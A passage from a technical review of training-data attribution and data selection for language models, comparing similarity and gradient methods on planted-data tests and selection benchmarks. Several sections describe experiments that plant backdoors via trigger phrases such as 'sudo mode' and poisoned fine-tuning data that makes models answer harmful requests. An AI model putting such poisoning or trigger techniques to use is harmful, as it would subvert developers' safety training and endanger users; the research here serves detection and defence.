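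One test fine-tuned a model on 20 harmful requests and answers mixed with 20, 60 or 230 ordinary instructions. The queries were other harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused this behaviour, since Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.48% of the test requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions alone and to 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture.

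Another test used three labelled datasets. The first contained sentences expressing one of five emotions, the second contained sentences transformed in one of ten ways (such as reversing the word order), and the third contained ten types of arithmetic problem. The task was to find the training examples in the same class as the query.

In the remaining test, the researchers planted backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained the models to comply with harmful requests that ended in a phrase such as "sudo mode" and to refuse harmful requests without one. A good method should rank the examples with the same trigger as the query first.

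The table gives the Llama 2 results as percentages. The gradient columns show the best of the three gradient scores on each measure.

| Examples to find | RepSim, accuracy | RepSim, coverage | Gradient, accuracy | Gradient, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 50% of the data | 97.5 | 97.9 | 95.0 | 65.5 |
| Harmful answers, 8% of the data | 97.7 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 14.3 |
| Same emotion | 88.5 | 48.0 | 33.2 | 27.5 |
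| Same sentence transformation | 100 | 98.3 | 39.0 | 24.4 |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 100 | 100 | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| Same trigger, one trigger in use | 100 | 99.9 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| Same trigger, five triggers in use | 100 | 91.3 | 42.6 | 26.9 |

RepSim also scored highest in almost every comparison on Mistral. The paper describes its identification rate for harmful data as nearly 100% in all settings, but this is true only of accuracy. When 8% of Mistral's training data was harmful, RepSim ranked a harmful example first for 96.0% of queries, but its top 20 places held on average only about three of the 20 harmful examples (a coverage rate of 16.1%), compared with one or two by chance.

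Many of the marked groups are easy to recognise without knowing anything about the model. Each type of arithmetic problem uses a single template with different numbers. Sentences without vowels look unlike any other kind of output. The backdoor answers have their own openings, such as "Sure daddy!" after the trigger "I am your daddy". In the paper's harmful-data example, the model answers a question about insider trading with a numbered plan, and RepSim's top result is a numbered plan for identity theft. The influence functions returned texts about recycling paper and about linear regression. A simple word search might have done well on several of these tests, but the study did not include one. RepSim's coverage was lowest for Llama 2 on the emotion dataset, where sentences in the same class express the same feeling but don't share a format.

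Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method ranked highest for the test cases. On the emotion and transformation datasets, RepSim's selections produced better models than the influence functions' selections did. On arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset. These retraining results show that RepSim's top-ranked examples are useful for the task, but a method could achieve the same results by matching each test case to its class, without identifying which members of the class had mattered.

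### Why the influence functions did badly

The 2024 paper offers three explanations, the first of which concerns the inverse Hessian. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which they call damping. If the Hessian is small compared with $\lambda$, then

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

and the influence function turns into an ordinary gradient product. Li and colleagues argue that this happens in large models because the Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. LiSSA did score almost the same as the plain gradient product in most of their tests.

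Low rank alone does not justify the approximation. In a direction with curvature $h$, the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda=0.1$ a flat direction has a weight of 10 and a direction with a curvature of 10 has a weight of about 0.1. If the gradients lie largely in the few curved directions, the Hessian still matters a lot. LiSSA estimates the inverse iteratively, and the researchers stopped after ten steps, which may also have kept its results close to the plain product.

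Their next explanation is that fine-tuning may not reach the optimum that the theory assumes. They computed the scores at a series of checkpoints. RepSim's accuracy stayed high throughout, while the influence functions' accuracy was low and unstable.

The paper treats the last explanation as the most fundamental. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 and raised the share of harmful answers by 90.71 percentage points. Fine-tuning on ordinary data moved them the same distance but raised the share by only 0.24 points. The paper concludes that changes in parameters do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour, so a score based on parameter changes is unsuitable. But the comparison is weak evidence against influence functions, because it measures only how far the parameters moved and not in which direction. An influence function multiplies the parameter change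 by the gradient of the query's loss, so two changes of equal length can have effects of opposite sign.

The lack of normalization may explain more, since none of the three gradient scores divides by the length of the gradients. When 8% of Llama 2's data was harmful, the plain gradient product ranked a harmful example first for only 0.1% of queries, compared with 8% for a random order. This suggests that a few ordinary examples with very long gradients ranked first for nearly every query. Gradient cosine would have corrected for gradient length, but the study did not test it. The results show that RepSim beat these influence functions, but they do not show how it compares with better gradient methods.

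### Wrong labels

In September 2026, largely the same group published tests in which RepSim did badly. One was the search for wrong CIFAR-10 labels described earlier, where 20% of the labels were wrong. Li and colleagues set aside 5,000 images with verified labels and used each method to look for the training images that most undermined correct predictions on those 5,000.

RepSim's AUPRC of 0.216 was barely above the 0.198 of a random order. TracIn scored highest, at 0.602, when the researchers used it to measure effects on the logit of the correct class. In the top tenth of each ranking, 83.1% of TracIn's images were mislabelled, compared with 21.9% of RepSim's. The gradient methods were sensitive to the choice of measurement, though. TracIn scored only 0.349 with the loss, which most researchers use by default.

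RepSim stayed close to chance at other noise rates. It scored 0.062 with 5% of labels wrong (chance was 0.050) and 0.367 with 40% wrong (chance was 0.395). Removing the top tenth of TracIn's ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Removing the top tenth of RepSim's ranking lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 points for removing images at random.

Randomly mislabelled images share no subject, style or class. The one exception to the poor results was on another network, VGG-19, where RepSim scored 0.369, better than the plain gradient product and LiSSA but well below TracIn's 0.801. A network that memorises a picture of a cat labelled "dog" may move the picture's hidden state towards those of the dogs, so the state can come to reflect the wrong label. The paper does not examine whether this happened.

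### A trigger that works only in one context

In the same 2026 study, the researchers planted a backdoor that was harder to recognise than those of 2024. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. Some questions had the heading "Review Set" and others "Practice Set", and some ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. Only the 500 poisoned examples, which had both the "Review Set" heading and the note, were given wrong answers. Another 500 examples had the note under the "Practice Set" heading but kept their correct answers. After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions with both features and answered about 94% of the others correctly.

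Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples. The ranges show the variation over three training runs. A random order scores 0.105.

| Model | Backdoor success | RepSim | TracIn, answer logit | Best other gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 0.492 ± 0.283 | 0.872 ± 0.028 | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.258 ± 0.235 | 0.855 ± 0.059 | 0.296 |
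| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 0.626 ± 0.243 | 0.464 ± 0.029 | 0.450 |

On Qwen3-8B, RepSim did much worse than TracIn but much better than the other gradient methods, including TRAK. It beat every other method on Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor was weakest, but with only three runs and wide ranges, that lead could be due to chance. Every run used the same training data, so the variation must come from differences in how the fine-tuned models represented the questions.

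RepSim's mistakes on Qwen3-8B show that it was matching the note. Its 500 top-ranked examples included, on average, about 240 poisoned examples and 106 of the harmless examples with the note, twice as many of the latter as a random order would select. TracIn's top 500 included about 420 poisoned examples and almost none of the harmless ones with the note.

Retraining without TracIn's top 500 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% after removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples. Retraining without RepSim's top 500 reduced it to 56.8% on average, with a range of ±41.1 points, so the removal seems to have worked in some runs and had little effect in others.

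In another check, the researchers kept the questions that set off the backdoor but used each method to rank training examples by how much they supported the correct answer instead of the backdoor answer. The poisoned examples work against the correct answer, so they should rank low. TracIn's AUPRC for finding them fell from 0.872 to 0.061, below chance, as it should. RepSim's stayed at 0.492 because its score in this experiment did not depend on the answer.

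### Unsafe replies and refusals

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) included a more realistic search for harmful data in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods in language models. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and used similar unsafe conversations as queries. In a harder version, they added between 66 and 121 conversations in which the assistant refuses an unsafe request. These requests resemble those in the unsafe conversations, but the replies train the model to refuse.

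The table gives the average AUPRC over three collections of unsafe conversations. LESS is the cosine similarity between gradients, corrected for the optimizer's step sizes. WildGuard is a separate language model trained to recognise unsafe content.

| Method | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, with refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.672 | 0.498 | 0.989 | 0.585 |
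| Gradient dot product | 0.522 | 0.326 | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 | 0.515 | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

RepSim's score on the larger model was almost perfect, but it fell by 0.4 when the refusals were added. These made up about a hundred of the 10,000 training examples. The gradient methods also lost accuracy, and RepSim remained the best attribution method on Llama-3.1-8B. The score of WildGuard, which takes the reply as well as the request as input, hardly changed. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are highly sensitive to similarity of style, even when two texts differ in intent.

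Missing normalization may have held back the influence functions in 2024. On Llama-3.1-8B, using gradient cosine instead of the gradient dot product raised the score from 0.371 to 0.567, which supports this explanation, but the score was still far below RepSim's.

The benchmark also includes a retraining experiment on data without refusals, in which the researchers removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest. They measured the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave the worst safety rating.

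| Examples removed | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| RepSim's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

LESS was much worse than RepSim at finding the unsafe conversations, yet removing the examples it selected produced the safer model on all three collections. LESS may have selected the unsafe conversations that affected the model most. However, the evidence is thin because the paper averages over five rounds of answers but does not report repeated retraining. The rise to 74.0% after removing unsafe data suggests that results vary widely by chance between training runs.

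The queries in these tests were prepared conversations. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia-1B's own unsafe replies instead, the gradient methods almost completely failed, with LESS falling from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench. They attribute this to noisy gradients. They do not give figures for RepSim. Attribution is supposed to explain what a model itself produced, so a test with prepared answers may be easier than the real task.

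### Tracing facts

In other tests, attribution methods must find the training texts that state a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They selected facts that a pretrained model did not seem to know, fine-tuned it on sentences that state them, and then checked whether the methods could find those sentences. Gradient products and hidden-state cosines both did worse than BM25, a standard word-matching search.

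Akyürek and colleagues point out two ways their test can give misleading results. A model may have partly learned a fact before fine-tuning, so the planted sentence has little effect on it. The test then penalises any method that correctly gives that sentence a low score. The queries and training sentences also share names and phrases, which favours word matching. They therefore built a second dataset of invented facts about invented entities, each with four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". The attribution methods were much more competitive on this dataset, especially when the wording varied.

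Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied the test to pretraining. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 365 million web passages and used 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in, as queries. For embedding similarity they used Gecko, a contrastively trained text encoder. Their own gradient method, TrackStar, compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity after reducing the weight of directions that all the queries share.

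They scored each method on mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and influence. MRR averages 1 divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact, so it is 1 if such a text always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. To estimate influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved text and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. The table gives the average change for the top ten texts. Each method searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in one version of the test and the whole pretraining corpus in the other.

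| Method | Wikipedia, MRR | Wikipedia, change in probability | Web corpus, MRR | Web corpus, change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

Embedding similarity was nearly twice as good as TrackStar at finding texts that state a given fact. But in the web corpus, training on TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the right answer about four times as much as training on the texts found by embedding similarity. TrackStar's texts had a larger effect than even the sentences known to state the fact. A method that ranked texts by their effect on the model would therefore fail a test that used those sentences as the planted examples.

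The measure of influence favours gradient methods, because a gradient product estimates the effect of one more training step. That effect may differ from what a text contributed during the original training. The experiment supports the claim that stating a fact and changing the model's answer are different properties, but it is weaker evidence of how much each text originally mattered.

Results also depend on how many texts a method searches. Chang and colleagues obtained an MRR of 0.401 with TRAK when each query came with only 300 distracting texts, as in earlier studies, but 0.001 when TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences. A good result on a small planted-data test may therefore not carry over to a full training set.

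Jiao and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of shared wording in a different way. They swapped the answers to factual prompts, though they describe this as paraphrasing. For example, half of the training examples whose answer was "Italy" might say "Canada" instead. The queries were new prompts to which the fine-tuned model consistently gave the swapped answer, and the targets were the training examples that had trained it to make the swap.

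On the two smaller models, gradient cosine found more of these examples than RepSim. On Llama-3.1-8B they were about equal, with 0.625 of the relevant examples in RepSim's top 50 and 0.626 in gradient cosine's. The researchers then removed the top ten examples for each entity and retrained. The model still gave the swapped answer to 20.2% of the queries after removing RepSim's choices, but to only 1.0% after removing gradient cosine's. Methods with nearly the same retrieval score can therefore select examples with very different effects. However, the difference was small on Pythia-1B (13.3% and 12.7%), and the experiment had no control that removed examples at random.

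### What the marked examples have in common

A planted-data test measures influence only if the marked examples are the influential ones and a method cannot find them by other means, such as a shared topic or format. WildGuard found most of the unsafe conversations in *DATE-LM* without access to the trained model or the queries. Its scores are not attribution, because they would be the same for a model that had never trained on those conversations. RepSim does use the model, but its high score on the same test could also come from recognising unsafe content.

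Similarity can find a group of examples that share a topic or format, whether or not the group had any influence. If the group differs from other examples only in its labels, comparing inputs does about as well as chance. A language model's training text normally includes the answer, but this may not help much if the answer is only one letter. RepSim could find whole conversations with unsafe replies but, as reported earlier, was at chance in finding wrong answers to science questions. Its results for the context-dependent backdoor and the refusals fell between these two. In both tests, the marked examples share most of their wording with harmless ones, and RepSim retrieved some of both.

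Even when the marked examples together caused the behaviour, some may have mattered more than others. In the backdoor experiment on Qwen3-8B, a version of TracIn included only about three quarters of the poisoned examples in its top 500. Removing those 500 still reduced the backdoor's success rate to 5.1%, about the same as removing all the poisoned examples. The remaining quarter could not sustain the backdoor alone, but the test penalises missing one of them as much as missing any other poisoned example.

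RepSim's successes may still be relevant to influence. A model that learns to comply with one harmful request will probably comply with others that it represents in a similar way, so closeness of hidden states may be part of how the training data had their effect. But a test on a distinctive group gives the same result even if closeness played no such part. The test is more informative if it includes similar examples that teach the opposite, as the refusals do. It also helps to change the behaviour being explained while keeping the same prompt, which is how the 2026 study showed that RepSim's score did not depend on the answer.

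### When finding the group is enough

Someone cleaning a dataset may not care which examples influenced the model. A developer whose model has learned to give harmful answers will usually want to delete all the harmful examples, including those that had no effect in this training run. Influence can also be a poor guide to what to delete, since each copy of a duplicated poisoned document may have a leave-one-out score near zero. RepSim needs only one bad output as a query. In *DATE-LM*'s tests on Llama-3.1-8B, it found unsafe conversations better than any of the gradient methods or specialised classifiers when the data contained no refusals.

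The argument holds as long as the unwanted examples look different from the ones worth keeping. A developer who deletes refusals along with unsafe conversations loses data meant to make the model safer. For mislabelled images, the search would waste the reviewer's time. The developer often won't know whether the unwanted examples look different, because they are still trying to find the cause of the bad behaviour. Retraining once without the top-ranked examples would show whether the behaviour goes away, and this is often feasible for a fine-tuned model. A content classifier may be a better choice if one exists for that kind of data, but it has to cover the problem in advance, whereas a similarity search can start from an unexpected output.

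Some uses of attribution, such as the data pricing that Jiao and colleagues mention, depend on the scores of individual examples, so finding the group is not enough. In the dog and ibuprofen example, a company that paid writers according to RepSim might pay more for the forum post than for the veterinary note, even though the post contradicts the answer.

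## Choosing training data by similarity

Developers also use attribution scores to decide what a model should train on next. They have a large pool of possible training examples, a few examples of the target task, and a budget that covers only part of the pool. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, state the aim as finding the $B$ examples in a pool $D$ that, after training, give the lowest average loss on $M$ target examples, or queries:

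$$\hat S=\arg\min_{S\subseteq D,\;|S|=B}\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(q_j,\theta^\star(S)\big)$$

Researchers can't try every subset, since there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten examples from 100. They instead score the examples one at a time, build a set from the scores, train a model on it and test the model on new questions from the target task. This test involves real training, but it measures the combined effect of the set rather than the effect of each example.

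### From scores to a training set

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer two questions, one about dogs and ibuprofen and one about dogs and chocolate, but can train it on only two documents. The pool contains two nearly identical notes on ibuprofen, a page on chocolate poisoning and a general page on pet care.

| Document | Cosine with ibuprofen question | Cosine with chocolate question | Average | Maximum |
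|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen note | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| Near-copy of the note | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.620 | 0.89 |
| Chocolate page | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| Pet-care page | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.55 |

Ranking by the average or by the maximum selects both ibuprofen notes and nothing on chocolate. Round-robin selection adds the most similar document not yet in the set for each query in turn, and repeats until the budget runs out. It selects one ibuprofen note and the chocolate page. All three methods use the same cosines, so a poor result may be due to the rule for combining scores rather than to the similarity measure. Round-robin selection covers all the queries but doesn't remove duplicates, so with only the ibuprofen question as a query, it would select both notes.

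### Pretraining text chosen with datamodels

*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) selects pretraining text by estimating its effect on the target task. It uses TRAK to estimate a datamodel of the loss on each target example, then averages each text's weight over all target examples and selects the texts with the lowest averages. Because the predicted loss is a sum of weights, this selection minimizes it.

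The pool was the English part of C4, a scrape of the web, divided into about 217 million passages. Engstrom and colleagues compared DsDm with random selection and with two methods that choose text resembling the target, Classifier and DSIR. Classifier trains a simple word-based model to tell target text from the rest of the pool and keeps the passages that look most like the target. DSIR samples passages so that their short word sequences match those of the target text.

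For each of four target tasks, the researchers trained models with 125 million parameters on six billion tokens. DsDm lowered the loss on all four tasks, and its models matched a larger model trained on random text with ten times the compute. Classifier and DSIR did as well as DsDm on one task, predicting the last word of a passage, but did not consistently beat random selection on the others. For SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia articles, Classifier and DSIR chose encyclopedia-like prose, while DsDm's choices included a sofa advertisement that posed a question to the reader.

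In a broader experiment, Engstrom and colleagues selected text for three tasks at once and tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. Average accuracy was 38.3% with DsDm, 36.3% with random text, 35.6% with Classifier and 35.2% with DSIR. Training on random text with twice the compute also gave 38.3%. Classifier and DSIR had targeted a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages instead of DsDm's three tasks, but they still did not beat random selection when given those tasks as targets. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that both methods chose cleaner but less diverse text. Neither method uses hidden states, so the experiment is evidence against selecting text by word-level resemblance and does not test RepSim.

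### LESS and the last token's state

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) did include hidden states. It studied instruction tuning, in which a language model trains on pairs of instructions and responses. Its gradient method, also called LESS, first fine-tunes the model for four passes over a random 5% of the pool, saving a checkpoint after each pass. At each checkpoint it computes a gradient for every example in the pool, adjusts it for the Adam optimizer and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. An example's score is the sum over checkpoints of the cosines between its gradients and the query gradients, weighted by the learning rate. The method uses cosines because short responses tend to have larger gradients, so a dot product would favour them.

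A benchmark often consists of several subtasks, such as school subjects or languages. LESS averages the query gradients within each subtask and gives each training example its highest score across the subtasks. Xia and colleagues used the same procedure for the hidden-state baseline but replaced the gradients with the last token's state in the final layer.

They selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples and used them to train the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, TyDiQA contains questions about passages in nine languages, and BBH contains reasoning problems.

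| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| Hidden-state cosine | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Hidden-state similarity did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. One query suggests that this was because it matched examples by language rather than by task. The query was a Bengali question about a passage, and the method's top result was a Bengali example of hate-speech detection. BM25's top result was a Bengali exercise in filling in missing words. LESS chose an English example that, like the query, required finding an answer in a passage.

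### RDS+ and larger pools

A year later, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* reported the opposite ranking. Its method, RDS+, combines the position-weighted average of hidden states described earlier with round-robin selection. The researchers pooled the original datasets behind Tülu 2, a collection of instruction data, without the usual downsampling. This gave them 5.8 million examples, from which they also drew a smaller pool of 200,000. They trained Llama 2 7B and averaged its scores over seven benchmarks, which added mathematics, coding, reading and open-ended chat to the subjects Xia and colleagues had tested.

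The first two columns of results below use a separate training set for each benchmark. The last column uses one set for all seven.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Embeddings, GTR-base | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Embeddings, NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
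| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

RDS+ had the highest average in every column. With 326,000 examples, it also beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture of the same size (49.5) and matched training on the whole pool (50.8). How well embedding similarity worked depended heavily on the encoder. NV-Embed-v2 led a major benchmark for text encoders at the time, yet on the full pool it did much worse than the older GTR-base.

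RDS+ has a less secure lead over LESS. On the three benchmarks Xia and colleagues had used, LESS averaged 48.7 and RDS+ 47.3. Most of the overall difference comes from coding, where RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS 19.6 on a test of only 148 problems. Without coding, RDS+ averages 48.9 and LESS 48.4. The researchers trained only one model per benchmark for each method. They did not run LESS on the full pool because computing gradients for 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints exceeded their budget.

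### Counting the cost of selection

A selection method should also beat the simplest alternative use of the same compute, which is to train on more random examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* estimates the total number of operations for a model with $N$ parameters, a pool of $P$ examples, a training set of $B$ examples and $T$ tokens per example:

$$C_{\text{random}}=12TNB,\qquad C_{\text{RDS+}}=4TNP+12TNB,\qquad C_{\text{LESS}}=18TNP+12TNB$$

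The compute totals for RDS+ and LESS both include the same term for two passes of training. Selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000 with RDS+ and training on them therefore takes 7.7 times as much compute as training on 10,000 random examples, and doing the same with LESS takes 31 times as much.

Equating the first two compute estimates shows that selecting $B$ examples with RDS+ and training on them takes as much compute as training on $B+P/3$ random examples. For a set of 326,000 selected from the full pool, that is about 2.3 million random examples. The researchers found that RDS+ became the better use of compute at roughly this set size, while random selection was better for smaller sets. The estimate may overstate the compute RDS+ needs, because $4TNP$ corresponds to two forward passes over the pool and encoding needs only one.

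### Comparisons with the same selection rule

Jiao and colleagues included data selection in their benchmark, DATE-LM, and used the same selection rule for every scoring method. For pretraining, they continued training a one-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on selected web text. To make the selection more diverse, they added random noise to the scores before taking the highest, with a temperature setting controlling the amount of noise. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks from an early and a later checkpoint, with compute relative to random selection.

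| Method | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| RepSim | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient cosine | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

The word search, RepSim and gradient cosine are almost tied, though they need very different amounts of compute. All three gained less than one point over random selection, even though the table shows each method at its best temperature. At a poor temperature, some did worse than random. The classifier, which rates how educational a page is without using any target examples, did best.

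For instruction tuning, Jiao and colleagues selected data for Llama 3 8B from the Tülu 3 collection, this time taking the highest-scoring examples. RDS+, used here without the round-robin step, scored 62.4 on MMLU, 59.6 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 66.9 on BBH. LESS scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2, and random selection averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. The three random runs on MMLU ranged from 59.4 to 60.9, so RDS+ probably has a real advantage on that benchmark, but it had none on GSM8K.

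Nayak and colleagues compared gradients from LESS, hidden states from RDS+ and embeddings from GTR, using round-robin selection with all three. They then divided the pool into ten bands by closeness to the queries, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band and measured its loss on the queries. If closeness predicts the effect of training, the nearest band should give the lowest loss and the farthest band the highest.

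Only the gradients produced this pattern consistently. With hidden states and embeddings, the correlation between distance and loss was weak, and each had one task where the farthest band gave the lowest loss. In the nearest band, however, embeddings gave higher accuracy on the target task than gradients did for four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Loss on a few model answers is an imperfect proxy for how often a model gets new questions right, especially when the answers are long.

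With training sets of 500 to 10,000 examples, gradients gave the best accuracy on three of the five tasks, and hidden states did on GSM8K. When Nayak and colleagues switched to another pool, Dolci Instruct, hidden states and embeddings matched or beat gradients on accuracy, though gradients still predicted the loss best. Random selection often caught up as the training set grew, and in some settings no method improved on the model without fine-tuning.

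They also offer a theoretical reason to choose data close to the queries. Under certain assumptions, the loss on the test set $\mathcal T$ after training on $S$ has an upper bound of the form

$$L_{\mathcal T}(\theta_S)\le W_1(S,Q)+W_1(Q,\mathcal T)+L_S(\theta_S)+\dots$$

where $W_1(S,Q)$ is the smallest average distance that the examples in $S$ would have to move to match the distribution of the queries $Q$. A selection of near-copies has a large $W_1$ if the queries are varied, so the bound favours coverage as well as closeness. But it includes the training error $L_S$, which can be high if the selected examples contradict one another. It also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and a distance that captures everything the loss depends on.

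### Why the studies disagree

The choice of pooling doesn't explain why hidden states did worse than random selection in 2024 but better in 2025. When RDS+ used only the last token's state, as Xia and colleagues had, its average score on the smaller pool fell from 46.4 to 45.4, which was still above LESS and random selection.

The rule for combining scores is a more likely cause. Xia and colleagues ranked examples by their maximum score over subtasks. Nayak and colleagues tested a similar rule, ranking examples by their highest similarity to any query, and it did consistently worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks, even with gradients. Averaging can also hurt performance. When one training set was selected for all seven benchmarks, replacing round-robin selection with averaged scores lowered RDS+ from 50.9 to 47.9, slightly below GTR embeddings with round-robin selection (48.0).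 Cosines were generally higher with the mathematics queries than with the chat queries, so the average favoured data for mathematics.

The composition of the pool matters too. About 71% of the 5.8 million examples came from a single dataset, Open Orca, while a small coding dataset contributed 0.3%. A random selection of 10,000 would contain about 34 examples from the coding dataset. RDS+ selected more of them for the coding benchmark, and more worked solutions for mathematics. Its mathematics score was 33.9, compared with 17.4 for unbalanced random selection. Finding a distinctive source in a mixed pool resembles the planted-data tests on which RepSim did well. Web text for pretraining has fewer distinct sources, which may be why selecting by similarity helped so little there.

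### Good training sets and single answers

A successful selection shows that the chosen examples, as a group, improved the model more than a random set of the same size would have. As with the planted groups, the result does not identify which examples helped and which did harm.

The gain may also have little to do with the target. *DeGMatch* (2026) describes a check in which several methods each selected 10,000 examples for each of five mathematics tests from a pool of 93,733. Two random selections would share about 5.6% of their combined examples. The overlap between a method's selections for different tests varied substantially across methods. A method that picks nearly the same examples for every test may be finding good mathematics data in general, although similar tests may also benefit from the same data. The success of the educational-value classifier shows that selecting for general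 quality can be enough to produce a gain.

The gain also depends little on which model supplies the vectors. RDS+ worked well when one model selected the data and a model from another family trained on it. LESS had a similar result: Mistral-7B scored 61.7 on TyDiQA when trained on data selected with Llama 2 7B's gradients, and 60.3 when trained on data selected with its own. Developers can therefore use a small model for selection, but an explanation of one model's answer has to depend on that model.

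Selection also differs from attribution in that it concerns future rather than past training. In the dog and ibuprofen example, training on 10,000 documents about pet health could improve a model's advice even if they included the forum post. But we could not tell from the improvement whether the veterinary note, the poisoning leaflet or some other document had produced the warning about ibuprofen.

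## How closely similarity and influence rankings agree

Two attribution methods can select quite different examples and still produce equally good training sets. Comparing how they rank the same training examples for the same query shows how closely they agree. This takes no retraining, but it doesn't show which ranking is right. In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only modest correlations between similarity and gradient rankings for BERT classifiers. Two 2026 studies compared rankings for language models and made conflicting recommendations about prefiltering, a common shortcut in which a quick similarity search picks candidates for a more compute-intensive influence function to rank.

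### Twelve methods and three measures

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families.

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | raw; scaled to length 1; adjusted for the Adam optimizer; weighted by an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Hidden states | last token; mean over tokens; summary of attention weights |
| External embeddings | Qwen3-Embedding-8B; llama-embed-nemotron-8b |
| Lexical overlap | BM25; TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight; Jaccard, the share of words two texts have in common |

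The study fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets using LoRA, producing 35 models. The datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each fine-tuned model, the study compared the methods on 1,000 random documents.

Their first measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the vectors behind the scores and doesn't involve a query. For each method, one fills a table $K$ with the dot products between all pairs of documents, after subtracting the average vector. CKA is the cosine between two such tables, treated as long vectors:

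$$\mathrm{CKA}(a,b)=\frac{\langle K_a,K_b\rangle}{\lVert K_a\rVert\,\lVert K_b\rVert}$$

The agreement measure is high if documents that are close together under one method are also close together under the other. A second version considers only each document's nearest neighbours.

Another measure is the correlation between the two methods' full rankings for a query. Schoenegger and Roth used Spearman's $\rho$, Kendall's $\tau$ and rank-biased overlap, which gives the most weight to the top of the list.

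The remaining measure is how well the difference between two documents' scores under method $a$ predicts which one method $b$ ranks higher. For each query, the researchers drew 2,000 random pairs of documents. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest, where guessing would be right half the time.

### Agreement within and between families

The methods mostly grouped by family. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. The only pairs from different families above 0.65 combined a lexical method with an embedding method. CKA was also generally high within families and low between them. The main exception was BM25 and the attention summary, which had fairly similar document tables but produced different rankings.

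Correlations between full rankings were weaker. Only the rankings from the two embedding models correlated strongly with each other, and the correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. These patterns varied little across base models and datasets.

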